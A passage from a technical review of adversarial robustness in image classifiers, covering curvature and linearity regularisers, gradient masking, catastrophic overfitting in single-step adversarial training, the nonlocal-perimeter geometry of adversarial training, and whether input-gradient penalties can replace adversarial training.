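| WRN-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

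This is good evidence that lowering curvature causes robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE as on par with adversarial training, but it trails by more than seven percentage points on ResNet-18. They suggest that adversarial training also acts on higher-order terms, or that their settings were not the best. Another possible reason is that CURE does not penalize the slope itself, so the loss 5s in the table above would incur no CURE penalty.

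Low curvature also has drawbacks. Explicit curvature penalties slow training by a factor of about four, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, which proposes larger learning rates as a faster way to lower input curvature. Its experiments tested whether explanations of predictions stayed stable under attack, but did not test the robustness of the predictions themselves. Kanai and colleagues found that flattening the loss in the input can make the adversarial loss less smooth in the weights. If the worst perturbation lies on a flat peak inside the allowed ball, a small change in the weights can shift that perturbation a long way, which also changes the weight gradient.

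### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the linearity gap itself. They first measured it in wide residual networks during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The number of PGD steps in the training attack made an enormous difference:

| PGD steps in training | Linearity gap | Robust accuracy |
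|---|---|---|
| 1 | near 10 | 0.0% |
| 2 | near 10 | 0.0% |
| 4 | near 0.1 | 45.9% |
| 8 | near 0.1 | 46.0% |
| 16 | near 0.1 | 46.1% |

A prediction can be wrong once the loss reaches log 2, about 0.69, so a gap of 10 makes the first-order split useless. Adversarial training with four or more steps produces networks for which the split is fairly accurate, although the training objective has no explicit term for linearity.

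The local linearity regulariser, LLR, asks for this directly:

minimise over θ: E [ L(x) + λ·γ + μ·|g·δ| ]

In the last term, δ is the perturbation at which the tangent is furthest from the loss. The method finds δ by gradient steps, as in PGD, but maximises this gap instead of the loss. The tangent's change along this δ can be smaller than ε‖g‖\*, its largest possible rise within the ε-ball, so the objective is not strictly an upper bound on the adversarial loss even with λ = μ = 1.

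LLR needed fewer steps than adversarial training. With two steps it reached 44.5% robust accuracy under the strongest attack in the study, where two-step adversarial training scored 0.0%. That attack targeted each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts. Here are the results for the main CIFAR-10 networks, which Qin and colleagues trained with the same architecture and learning-rate schedule:

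| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training had the highest accuracy under the weaker attack, but its accuracy fell by eight points under the stronger one, while LLR's fell by three. Qin and colleagues took this as a sign of some gradient masking in the adversarially trained network. CURE had the lowest accuracy under both attacks. A CURE network published earlier reached 37.6% under the strongest attack, so the newer training recipe raised CURE's accuracy by about eight points. That gain is larger than the difference between any two methods in the last column.

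On ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, LLR with two steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. LLR trained in 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255, both methods scored about 6%, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower. These were leading results in 2019 and networks have since improved, but the comparison of one-step and multi-step training still holds.

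The gap term does part of the work of a slope penalty. For cross-entropy, the loss curves wherever the predicted probabilities change, and the Fisher matrix F from the analysis of TRADES describes that curvature. F is a weighted sum over classes, and the term for the correct class is p(y) times the product of g with its transpose. If the loss is close to the quadratic approximation with F as its Hessian, then

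(g·δ)² ≤ δᵀFδ / p(y) ≤ 2γ / p(y)

A small gap therefore implies a small slope wherever the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability p(y). At a badly misclassified input, p(y) is close to zero and the bound barely limits the slope, so the loss can be steep and almost linear.

Qin and colleagues prove a version of this bound with an explicit error term, and conclude that the gap alone is a sufficient regulariser. Their experiments only partly support this. When they penalised only the gap and dropped the slope term, robust accuracy fell from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

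### Gradient masking

A strongly curved loss can also cause gradient masking, which makes a network look robust when it is not. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at one machine-learning conference, found that seven relied on gradient masking, and built attacks that got around it.

A common sign of gradient masking, described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that attacks without access to the gradients succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked CURE for this and found no sign of masking, since their wide network kept 44.5% accuracy under a gradient-free attack and 41.1% under 100 steps of PGD. Such a result does not rule out masking, however. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues,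 2022) studies defences that inject random noise and argues that the usual list of five signs does not cover every case.

A recent example shows how large the illusion can be. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network guesses a class at random according to its predicted probabilities, receives a reward if the guess is right, and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded guesses. They compared it with ordinary supervised training on a six-layer network for CIFAR-10:

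| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 PGD, radius 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, radius 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, radius 16/255 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| First attack in AutoAttack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| ℓ2 examples made on the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The 51-point advantage under ℓ2 PGD shrinks to between one and four points under the other attacks. The ℓ2 figure overstates robustness. A perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.5 on these images, so it lies well inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 7. Every image on which the ℓ∞ attack succeeded is therefore also vulnerable within the ℓ2 ball. The true ℓ2 robust accuracy is at most 4.2%, and the ℓ2 attack missed harmful perturbations on about half of the test images.

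Zou and colleagues trace the failure to unstable gradients. The cosine between successive gradients during an attack was about 0.8 on the supervised network but fell as low as −0.2 on the network trained with reinforcement learning, so consecutive steps partly cancelled. They think the ℓ∞ attack is less affected because it uses only the signs of the gradient. The average gradient norm at clean images was only about 10% lower after reinforcement learning, so the slope at the data points explains little of the apparent gain.

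Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave an advantage that held under AutoAttack's targeted attacks, 35.4% against 21.8% for supervised adversarial training. But reinforcement learning took about 15 times as long as supervised training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can cause gradient masking if its attack takes only one step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255. The network became steadily more robust for about 22 epochs. Then its accuracy under PGD abruptly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. This collapse is called catastrophic overfitting.

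The loss 10s − 50s² in the earlier table shows how this can happen. FGSM training evaluates the loss only at the end of a full step. A network can lower the loss there by reducing the slope, which makes it more robust, or by curving the loss back down, which doesn't. While the loss stays nearly linear, the network can only reduce the slope, so FGSM training works much like a gradient penalty. Before the collapse, the PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss.

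Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the change with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at x and at a random point in the perturbation ball. It equals one if the loss is linear in the ball. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradients at neighbouring points became almost perpendicular.

They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, so even a small perturbation switched many ReLU units on or off and changed the gradient's direction. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a single filter responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

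An earlier remedy was to start FGSM from a random point in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this helps mainly by shortening the perturbations, which keeps them where the loss is closer to linear, and not by making them more diverse, as its inventors thought. Plain FGSM with the step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. PGD training also worked just as well when they forced every perturbation to a corner of the ball, so diversity was not essential. The random start only postponed the failure to larger radii, and training with it at a radius of 10/255 ended at 0% robust accuracy.

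Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a multiple of this penalty to FGSM training:

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)), averaged over random η in the ball

The cosine ignores the length of the gradients. If every gradient shrinks by a factor of a thousand, a gradient penalty on the squared norm and the CURE penalty both fall by a factor of a million, but GradAlign does not change. A network therefore cannot lower the GradAlign penalty just by becoming more confident. For the same reason, GradAlign does not reduce the slope, so training still relies on the FGSM examples for that. FGSM training with GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32/255, using about three times the computation of plain FGSM training.

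Catastrophic overfitting is not inevitable without such a penalty. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at radii of 2/255 and 4/255. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18 and training schedule, keeping for each run the weights that did best against PGD on held-out images. Some of the results under AutoAttack were:

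| Training | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with larger random noise (N-FGSM) | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| ELLE, a newer local linearity penalty | 32.5% | 49 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

GradAlign improves greatly on plain FGSM, but extra noise achieved nearly the same gain in a third of the time. ELLE's results had a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Its average under 50-step PGD was still 47.2%, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of the failure.

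### Why training does not recover, and how to avoid the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed roughly three quarters of the robustness, so the training loss does almost nothing to push the optimiser back towards the robust weights. Accuracy under a weaker attack, three-step PGD with small steps, rose to 86% after the collapse, so weak multi-step attacks can't be relied on to detect it.

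Pan's solution is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops too far. The underlying method also penalises the squared difference between the logits at clean and attacked inputs, which for small perturbations is a Jacobian penalty along the attack direction. About half of the runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Robust accuracy with the reset averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, almost equal to multi-step training. The reset does not stop plain FGSM training from collapsing, because the averaged weights eventually drift as well.

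*SORA* changes the length of the attack step to suit the curvature. Its starting observation is that a collapsed network, trained with FGSM at 8/255, can fail against an FGSM step of 2/255 but resist one of 6/255. The loss rises and falls along the attack direction, much as in the last row of the earlier table. The method estimates where the loss peaks. Let g be the gradient before a step of size α along sign(g), and g′ the gradient after it. The slope along the step changes from ‖g‖₁ to sign(g)·g′. If the loss is quadratic and this slope is falling, it reaches zero at a step size of

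α / (1 − v), with v = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁

For example, if the slope halves over a step of 4/255, the peak is at 8/255. In practice, SORA uses a constant of 0.02 in place of α, averages v over earlier batches, and caps the result at twice the radius. Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds almost no computation. The cosine between these two gradients started to drop about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD diverged, so it also gives an early warning.

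On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at the cap for nearly all of training, which suggests the loss was already straight enough. The adjustment mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy there, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. Without the curvature-based step size, SORA's accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. SORA also draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the estimated size. The paper attributes part of the benefit to this variety, but removing the random draw lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. That fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that diverse perturbations matter less than keeping the step where the loss is still rising.

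## Adversarial training of yes-or-no classifiers as a penalty on the decision boundary

An adversary can flip a yes-or-no classifier's answer with a small perturbation when the input is close enough to the decision boundary, and adversarial training does change such classifiers. The first-order split into a clean loss and a gradient penalty does not capture this effect if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This 0-1 loss is constant on each side of the boundary, so its input gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it does not exist. The gradient penalty is therefore zero for any input off the boundary, even one that a small perturbation would push across it.

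Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022) proved in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* that adversarial training with this loss adds a penalty to the ordinary error rate. The penalty measures the size of the decision boundary and has an exact formula at every radius.

### The nonlocal perimeter

Let A be the region of inputs that the classifier labels 1, and let the adversary move each input by less than ε in some norm. As in the analysis of TRADES, the attack adds a boundary error, which comes from inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie less than ε from the boundary:

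adversarial error = ordinary error + ε · Per(A)

where ε · Per(A) is the share of the data in two strips along the boundary. The strip just outside A counts only class 0, and the strip just inside counts only class 1. Each strip is ε wide, so dividing its share of the data by ε leaves roughly the length of the boundary times the density of the data there. Bungert and colleagues call Per(A) a nonlocal perimeter because it depends on data up to ε away from the boundary.

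A threshold classifier makes the identity easy to check. Let the inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let an input x belong to class 1 with probability x. The classifier answers 1 above 0.5, and ε is 0.1:

| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | above 0.5: 0.125 | below 0.5: 0.125 | 0.25 |
| New errors under attack | 0.4 to 0.5: 0.055 | 0.5 to 0.6: 0.055 | 0.11 |
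| All errors under attack | above 0.4: 0.18 | below 0.6: 0.18 | 0.36 |

The perimeter is 0.11/0.1 = 1.1. A classifier that always outputs 1 has no boundary, so its perimeter is zero, but its ordinary error is 0.5. Once the radius exceeds about 0.21, this classifier has a lower adversarial error than the threshold at 0.5.

TRADES gives the boundary error an adjustable weight. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, point out that changing this weight is equivalent to changing the mix of ordinary and adversarial error. A weight of one half gives an equal mix of the two. The same factor of one half appears in the first-order split, but here it is exact. A weight of six gives six times the adversarial error minus five times the ordinary error.

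The identity also shows how the penalty affects the boundary's shape. Suppose a strip labelled 0, narrower than 2ε, cuts through the region labelled 1. Every class 0 input in the strip is within ε of the region labelled 1, so the adversary can already get it misclassified. Relabelling the strip as 1 therefore doesn't raise the adversarial error, and may lower it by letting some class 1 inputs be classified correctly under attack. Bungert and colleagues proved more generally that growing A by ε and then shrinking it by ε never raises the adversarial error. For Euclidean perturbations, they also proved that some optimal region has a boundary without corners, even if the best ordinary classifier has a ragged one.

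Random noise does not produce a perimeter penalty, because it can correct errors as well as cause them. In the threshold example, shifting each input by +0.1 or −0.1 at random raises the error by only 0.01. Bungert and colleagues also consider an adversary who can only accept or refuse a random shift. This adversary refuses shifts that would correct errors, which raises the error by 0.055 and restores a perimeter-type penalty.

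### From regions to real-valued outputs

The perimeter extends to a classifier with a real-valued output u(x) between 0 and 1. For class 0 the adversary wants to raise u, and for class 1 to lower it. The nonlocal total variation, TV(u), is the average change the adversary can achieve, divided by ε. If the loss is the absolute error |u(x) − y|, then

adversarial loss = clean loss + ε · TV(u)

again exactly and at any radius. Lunk and colleagues used this penalty in their study of sparse gradients.

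If u takes only the values 0 and 1, TV(u) is the perimeter. If u is smooth and ε is small, the adversary can change u(x) by about ε times the dual norm of its gradient, so TV(u) is close to an average gradient norm. Compare a ramp and a step on the data from the threshold example, again with ε = 0.1:

| Output | Average slope where it exists | TV(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, u(x) = x | 1 | 0.997 |
| Step from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |

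The value for the ramp is slightly below 1 because inputs near the ends of the interval have no room for a full perturbation. A gradient penalty is almost correct for the ramp but misses the jump in the step function, while the total variation accounts for both functions.

By the coarea formula, TV(u) is the sum, over all levels t, of the perimeters of the regions where u is at least t. Bungert and colleagues used this to replace a hard search over regions with a convex problem over functions. Solving the convex problem also solves the original one, because for almost any level t, the region where an optimal u is at least t is an optimal region.

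In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) rewrote the penalty as a maximum over random walks, in which each input jumps to a random point in the ball around it. Similar formulas for the ordinary total variation led to fast algorithms for removing noise from images. Bungert and Schmitt suggest using their formula to develop algorithms for adversarial training in the same way, but their results are theoretical.

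### What Gamma-convergence adds

For a fixed region with a smooth boundary and continuous data densities, the nonlocal perimeter approaches the boundary's length weighted by the data density as ε shrinks. This limit alone does not determine which classifier adversarial training selects. For example, suppose an objective equals t², except for a dip to −1 between t = 1 and t = 1 + ε. As ε shrinks, the objective's value at any fixed t eventually becomes t², which is smallest at t = 0, but its minimiser stays near 1.

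Gamma-convergence rules this out with two requirements. If regions approach A as ε shrinks, their perimeters must not settle below the limit perimeter of A. For every A, some sequence of approaching regions must also reach that value. Bungert and Stinson proved both for Euclidean perturbations on a bounded domain, with these assumptions on the class densities:

- Both densities are bounded.
- They may jump, but their total variation is finite.
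- Their sum stays above some positive constant, although either class may be absent from part of the domain.

They then studied the classifiers that minimise the adversarial error. Many regions can share the lowest possible ordinary error, for instance when the two classes are equally likely over a whole area. Under one further condition, a subsequence of the minimisers approaches a region with the smallest limit perimeter among these. A Taylor expansion of the objective at a fixed classifier cannot establish this.

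The further condition is that regions close to the selected one reach its limit perimeter while differing from it by a volume that shrinks faster than ε. One of Bungert and Stinson's own examples shows why it matters. Inputs lie between −2 and 2, with these densities in sixteenths:

| | −2 to −1 | −1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Class 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

A classifier that answers 1 above a threshold has the lowest ordinary error, 4/16, for any threshold from −1 to 1. At −1, the perimeter is 5/16 for small ε, but moving the threshold left by ε lowers it to 3/16, because no class 1 inputs remain in the strip. The limit perimeter at −1 is therefore 3/16, against 4/16 for the other thresholds. Bungert and Stinson conclude that the threshold at −1 solves the limit problem, which is correct, but adversarial training does not select it:

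| Threshold | Ordinary error | New errors under attack | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 − ε | 4/16 + 3ε/16 | 3ε/16 | 4/16 + 6ε/16 |
| −1 | 4/16 | 5ε/16 | 4/16 + 5ε/16 |
| 0 | 4/16 | 4ε/16 | 4/16 + 4ε/16 |

The shift that lowers the perimeter increases ordinary error by more than it reduces the perimeter penalty. No region does better than the threshold at 0 for any radius up to 0.5, so adversarial training can keep that threshold as ε shrinks. According to Bungert and Stinson's summary, a smooth boundary is enough for the further condition, but their detailed discussion also requires continuous densities, which this example lacks.

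### The cost of a boundary's direction

The perturbation norm enters through the width of the strips. Take a straight boundary in the plane with a unit normal n, the vector of Euclidean length one perpendicular to it. A perturbation of size ε can move an input towards the boundary by at most ε‖n‖\*, where ‖n‖\* is the dual norm. The strips therefore have that Euclidean width, and with evenly spread data the cost per unit length is proportional to ‖n‖\*:

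| Boundary | Unit normal | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel to an axis | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tilted | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Diagonal | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |

Under ℓ∞, the penalty per unit length is √2 times as large for a diagonal boundary as for an axis-parallel one, because the adversary can move both coordinates by ε at once. Under ℓ2, the penalty is the same for every direction, and under ℓ1, it is smallest for a diagonal boundary.

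ℓ∞ training does not always replace diagonals with axis-parallel pieces, because the two can have the same penalty in the limit of small ε. A diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has length √2 and a penalty of √2 · √2 = 2. A staircase between the same points has length 2 and also a penalty of 2. Under ℓ2, the penalty is 2 for the staircase and only 1.41 for the diagonal. The ℓ∞ preference for axis-parallel boundaries is clearer for closed regions. Among regions of area 1, the ℓ∞ penalty is 4 for an axis-parallel square, 4.51 for a circle and 5.66 for a square standing on its corner.

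The published results agree with this calculation, but not all of them address it. The exact identity holds for any norm. Bungert and Stinson treat only Euclidean perturbations, so when their limit perimeter depends on direction, the dependence comes from jumps in the densities. The closest match is the limit penalty of Lunk and colleagues, which is the dual norm of the output's gradient, weighted by the data density. At a sharp step the gradient points along n, which gives ‖n‖\* per unit length. In their two-dimensional experiment, the best ordinary classifier was not unique inside a square. Ordinary training produced a strongly oscillating boundary there, while adversarial training produced a shorter one with axis-parallel stretches.

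### How far the boundary moves

If the best ordinary classifier is unique, the penalty can only shift its boundary. In the threshold example, if the data density is 2x instead of uniform and the class probabilities stay the same, the best ordinary threshold is still 0.5. But at ε = 0.05 the best adversarial threshold is about 0.44, where fewer inputs are close enough to the boundary to attack.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounded this shift for any norm. If the two class densities cross at a nonzero rate, the boundary moves by at most a constant times √ε when the original boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε when it is smooth in a sense suited to the norm. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) had given a bound proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)) for inputs with d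 values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of ε = 8/255, ε^(1/(d+2)) is about 0.999, which makes that earlier bound almost uninformative.

The new rates do not depend on the dimension d, but the constant for smooth boundaries still grows in proportion to d. The version for finite data needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. With ten input values and a radius of 0.1, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples, so the theorem cannot explain results on image datasets.

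Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, described how the decision boundary moves under Euclidean perturbations. They repeat a modified form of adversarial training. Each round starts from the previous classifier, and changing an input's label carries a larger penalty the further the input lies from the previous boundary. As ε shrinks, the boundary follows a weighted mean curvature flow, which pulls in bulges and moves the boundary towards regions with less data. Without the distance weighting, the repeated scheme would leave a smooth starting boundary where it is once ε is small. The result supports the idea that adversarial training shortens the boundary locally, but it applies to the modified scheme rather than to standard adversarial training.

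### Many classes, cross-entropy and networks

With more than two classes, the adversarial error is still the ordinary error plus the share of inputs that are classified correctly but change label under some allowed perturbation. The geometry is harder because a single region no longer describes the classifier and several boundaries can meet at a point. Bungert and colleagues left the multiclass case to later work. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) studies whether optimal classifiers exist, but Morris and colleagues still list the rates for many classes as an open problem. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) extends the geometric view to probabilistic robustness, a weaker requirement than resisting every perturbation in the ball.

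With cross-entropy, the adversarial loss can also be written exactly as the clean loss plus a remainder. The remainder resembles the total variation of log u, but Bungert and colleagues found it harder to interpret as a boundary. They also warn that optimizing over functions may no longer give the same solutions as optimizing over regions.

The identity holds for the decision region of any given network, but most of the theorems about optimal classifiers apply when the region can take any shape. A model limited to certain shapes may have no boundary that is both accurate and short. For example, Morris and colleagues cite a problem built by Tsipras and colleagues in which no linear classifier has both low ordinary error and low adversarial error.

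The limit theorem of Lunk and colleagues narrows this gap for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It allows cross-entropy as the clean loss, but the penalised objective then only approximates adversarial training. Its conditions hold, for instance, with n examples, n hidden units and a radius of n^(−1/3). On CIFAR-10, training with the total variation penalty gave results very similar to those of adversarial training, with slightly higher robust accuracy and sparser gradients.

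## Can a gradient penalty replace adversarial training?

Computing the total variation penalty requires the same search for a worst-case perturbation as adversarial training, so it saves no computation. A gradient penalty doesn't require this search, so it could replace adversarial training with less computation if it protected networks equally well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient penalties and adversarial training worked equally well on CIFAR-10, but at a perturbation radius of only 1.3 brightness levels. Most work on robustness uses radii several times larger.

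### Early comparisons

In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed double backpropagation, a gradient penalty, as a defence against adversarial examples. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman's *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* described the evidence for such penalties as mixed and noted that none had yet competed with multi-step adversarial training.

Finlay and Oberman thought that double backpropagation would not scale to large networks, so they replaced it with a finite difference:

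1. Compute the input gradient and turn it into a direction d of ℓ2 length one. Against ℓ∞ attacks, d is the rescaled vector of the gradient's signs.
2. Compute the loss a short distance away, at x + hd, with h = 0.01.
3. Square the slope (L(x + hd) − L(x))/h and add a multiple of it, λ/2, to the clean loss.
4. Backpropagate to the weights, treating d as a constant.

Because d is constant, step 4 is ordinary backpropagation. The finite difference method was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST and 50% faster on CIFAR-10. Finlay and Oberman also argued that the finite difference discourages curvature, since it includes the error of the linear approximation over the step. This effect must be tiny at this h, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the step changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 0.00018, less than a hundredth of an 8/255 radius.

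They trained ResNeXt-34 networks with ReLU activations on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with four methods, one of them gradient-free. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed:

| Training | Clean | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
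| 7-step PGD at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| 7-step PGD at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman call the gradient penalty competitive with adversarial training and say it trails by about five percentage points. That figure compares it with a network adversarially trained at 2/255, with both tested against attacks of size 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 led the penalty by almost 13 points under the same attacks. Adversarial training at 2/255 also beat the stronger penalty on all three measures of accuracy, so the penalty's only clear advantage was speed.

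On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with a squared ℓ2 penalty in 33 hours on four consumer GPUs. The extra training time is listed as 50% in the paper's introduction but 61% to 67% in its table. Under attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 47% of images, compared with 10% after ordinary training. At 8/255, the penalized network's figure fell to 4%. They lacked the computing resources to run adversarial training on ImageNet for comparison.

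Helland and VanHoudnos compared more methods on CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 for 15 epochs with each and attacking it with 50 steps of ℓ∞ PGD at radii up to 50/255. TRADES gave the most robust network, with PGD and FGSM training close behind. An ℓ1 gradient penalty and the Frobenius form of the Fisher penalty gave less robustness than these three methods but more than ordinary training. Weak penalties cannot fully explain this lower robustness, because a weak penalty should leave clean accuracy nearly intact, and the two penalised networks had the lowest clean accuracy. The comparison left out the TRADES network with a weight of 10,000, which labelled every image a ship. No attack could change its answer, but its robust accuracy was 10% because the ten classes are equally common.

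### A transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came much closer to adversarial training in 2024. Their network was Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activations. Starting from an ordinary pretrained network, they trained it on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the objective

0.8·L(x) + 1.2·ε·‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255

Dividing by 0.8 gives L(x) + 1.5·ε·‖g‖₁, which is the first-order adversarial loss for a radius of 6/255. The penalty was therefore half as strong again as the first-order split prescribes for the attack radius of 4/255. For comparison, they trained the same network with three-step PGD (PGD-3) at 4/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was:

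| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| PGD-3 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, the gradient penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy without training on any perturbed images. Roth and colleagues had expected such penalties to protect poorly against multi-step attacks.

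The gap widens with the radius, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255. The gap at the smaller radii may be understated, because adversarial training at those radii would probably do better there than training at 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, the gap kept growing beyond 4/255 but stayed below ten points at every radius up to 32/255. That limit is weaker evidence of similar robustness at large radii, where the gap has to close because both networks eventually fail on almost every image.

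A stronger penalty, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, raised robust accuracy slightly, to 52.5%, but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%. Combining the two methods helped even less. Training the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty computed at PGD-perturbed images raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5%.

The same group also reported a close result on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the penalty reached 39.6% accuracy and adversarial training with PGD-3 reached 42.1%. Clean accuracy was 77.7% with the penalty and 69.8% with PGD-3. The PGD-3 baseline looks weak, though, since Pan and Yao's multi-step training reached 50.5% with the same type of network. The gap may therefore be small more because the baseline was poor than because the penalty worked well.

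### Why ReLU gets in the way

Why did this penalty succeed on ImageNet when earlier ones had fallen short? Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected the activation function and tested this on a ResNet-50. They replaced its ReLUs, fine-tuned each version for three epochs to recover its accuracy, and trained it for 50 epochs with either method. The results on ImageNet at 4/255 were:

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | PGD-3, clean | PGD-3, AutoAttack |
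|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

With either smooth activation, the penalty comes within three points of adversarial training. With ReLU, it ruins even the clean accuracy.

The gradient of the penalty with respect to the network's parameters does not account for units switching on or off. Take a single unit that computes max(0, 10x + b), at the input x = 0. If b = 0.05, the unit is on and its slope is 10. Lowering b by 0.1 would switch the unit off and reduce both the slope and the penalty to 0. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero, because the slope stays at 10 until b reaches zero and then drops to 0. Double backpropagation therefore produces no update to b. It can only shrink the weights of units that are already on, and it cannot anticipate when an update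 will switch on a steep unit.

If the unit uses GeLU instead, its slope changes gradually with b. At b = 0 the slope is 5, and its derivative with respect to b is about 8, so lowering b by 0.1 reduces the slope to about 4.2. The optimiser can use this derivative to reduce the slope. Adversarial training does not need the slope's derivative, because it differentiates the loss only once, and the loss has no jumps at ReLU's kinks.

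The collapse to 6.8% occurred at one penalty strength, and ReLU networks can do better. Finlay and Oberman's reached 41.3% on CIFAR-10. The optimiser also matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks collapsed at useful penalty strengths without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, or if the learning rate during warm-up was too high. Helland and VanHoudnos used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a standard ResNet, which may partly explain why their penalised networks did so poorly.

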